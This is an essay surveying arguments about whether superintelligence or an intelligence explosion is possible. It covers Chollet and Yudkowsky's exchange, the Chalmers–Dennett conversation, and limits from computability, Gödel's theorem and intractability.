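François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, published an essay in 2017 arguing that an intelligence explosion, in which each AI quickly designs a better one, is impossible. He gave several reasons:

- There is no such thing as general intelligence. Every mind is specialised for its own body, surroundings and problems.
- Very intelligent people don't have proportionally great power over the world, so intelligence alone achieves less than people suppose.
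- No single person could design an AI better than a human mind. Civilisation as a whole does that sort of work, using books, computers and the efforts of billions of people.
- When one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. Scientific progress has stayed roughly linear even though science keeps producing better tools for science.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied point by point later that year, in an article published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet had based his first point on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, three coin tosses have eight possible sequences. If all eight are equally likely, heads and tails follow any first two tosses equally often, so every rule for predicting the third toss is right half the time.

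Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics but denied that it matters here, because the real world isn't a random selection from all possible worlds. After a thousand heads in a row, a sensible person expects another, and Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability at 1,001 in 1,002. The rule works for coins with any bias, but a person can also notice patterns it misses, such as alternating heads and tails. So some minds are more general than others in the real world. People, unlike octopuses, can work on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it.

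He replied to most of the other points by asking why they don't also rule out humans. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and even the smartest chimpanzees never built a rocket, but a species with somewhat different brains still reached the Moon. He thinks human ability covers only a narrow range, so he considers human geniuses a poor guide to what a very different mind could do. On linear progress, he pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially.

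Asking whether an argument rules out humans is a very good test. An argument must be faulty if the same reasoning would have shown that nothing could ever be much more intelligent than a chimpanzee. But the existence of humans doesn't show that intelligence can rise as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. Yudkowsky also relied heavily on AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. As with chess, this is weak evidence about tasks that don't allow such practice. He said he was only testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

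Chollet's essay and MIRI's article differ less about superintelligence than their titles and examples suggest. In a passage that MIRI's article quotes, Chollet wrote that civilisation "will create superhuman AI", perhaps over centuries, and he expected AI systems to keep improving after that with civilisation's help. He denied only that one system would rapidly get ahead by redesigning itself. Even the steady progress he predicted could eventually produce a superintelligence, because steady growth passes any given level if it continues long enough. Someone who wants to use his essay against superintelligence itself would also need to argue that progress will stop not far above the human level.

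In March 2019, the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett held a public conversation in Brooklyn, which the website Edge published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* They had disagreed for decades about consciousness, but both accepted that superintelligence was possible in principle. Dennett doubted that people would, or should, build such minds. He had written in 2017 that AI with a mind like ours was possible in principle but would cost too much and give people nothing they really needed. He wanted developers to build intelligent tools instead of artificial colleagues. His doubts about cost and purpose resemble those about making gold from lead, which is possible but too expensive to be worthwhile.

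### What a valid proof would need

A proof that people can't build a superintelligence would have to describe superintelligence precisely enough to reason about it. It would also need a premise that covers every possible design, as the conservation of energy does, and a reason superintelligence would violate that premise. The premise must not rule out anything that already exists, such as human beings or machines that classify photographs. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument doesn't meet this last requirement, and Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown that their premise covers every design.

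Computer science has results that cover every possible program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose there were one, called *H*. Someone could then write a program *D* that runs *H* on a copy of *D*, then runs for ever if *H* predicts that *D* will stop, and stops if *H* predicts that *D* will run for ever. *H* is wrong about *D* either way, so no such program can exist. Problems like this, which no program can solve in every case, are called undecidable.

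No machine, however intelligent, can work out for every program whether it will eventually stop, but people can't either. For example, nobody knows whether a program would ever stop if it checked the even numbers from 4 upwards until it found one that isn't the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and remains unproved, is false. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that no machine will ever break the laws of physics or compute something that Turing's idealised computer can't. He argues that the second limit also applies to people with pen and paper and unlimited time. If he is right, that limit doesn't prevent machines from overtaking people.

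Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements. Roger Penrose argues that this limit applies to machines but not to people, because mathematicians can see that such statements are true when a machine following the rules can't. The usual objection is that mathematicians can see this only if they know that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows whether the rules that describe their own thinking are consistent. Even if Penrose is right, his conclusion applies only to ordinary computers. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows for some other kind of computation in the brain, which an artificial device might share.

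Limits on efficiency don't make human ability the maximum either. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is intractable in general, for machines as well as people, and 20 cities already allow about 6 × 10^16 round trips. People struggle to find the shortest route through even a few dozen. Yet in 2006 researchers used a computer to find the shortest route through 85,900 points in the layout of a computer chip, and to prove that it was the shortest.

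Another argument against intractability claims is that a physical process produced people. Guerzhoy reasons that if no physical process could produce human-level language in a reasonable time, then either an extraordinarily unlikely event happened on Earth or the standard assumptions about intractable problems are false. He finds the second easier to believe. But Shulman and Bostrom's work on evolution shows that observers would find such an event in their own past however unlikely it was. Guerzhoy's argument therefore counts against the sceptic's position but doesn't refute it. It also applies only up to the human level.

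A sceptic might do better to study tasks than to look for a universal limit on computation. At some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, people can already perform perfectly, so no machine could beat them. If people were already close to the best possible performance at a large share of cognitive tasks, nobody could build a superintelligence in the defined sense. Narayanan and Kapoor make a prediction of this kind about one task, geopolitical forecasting. To extend the argument, a sceptic would need a representative sample of tasks and an estimate of the best possible performance at each. Even if machines could not outperform people at most tasks, they might vastly outperform them at others, which could include designing weapons or doing scientific research.
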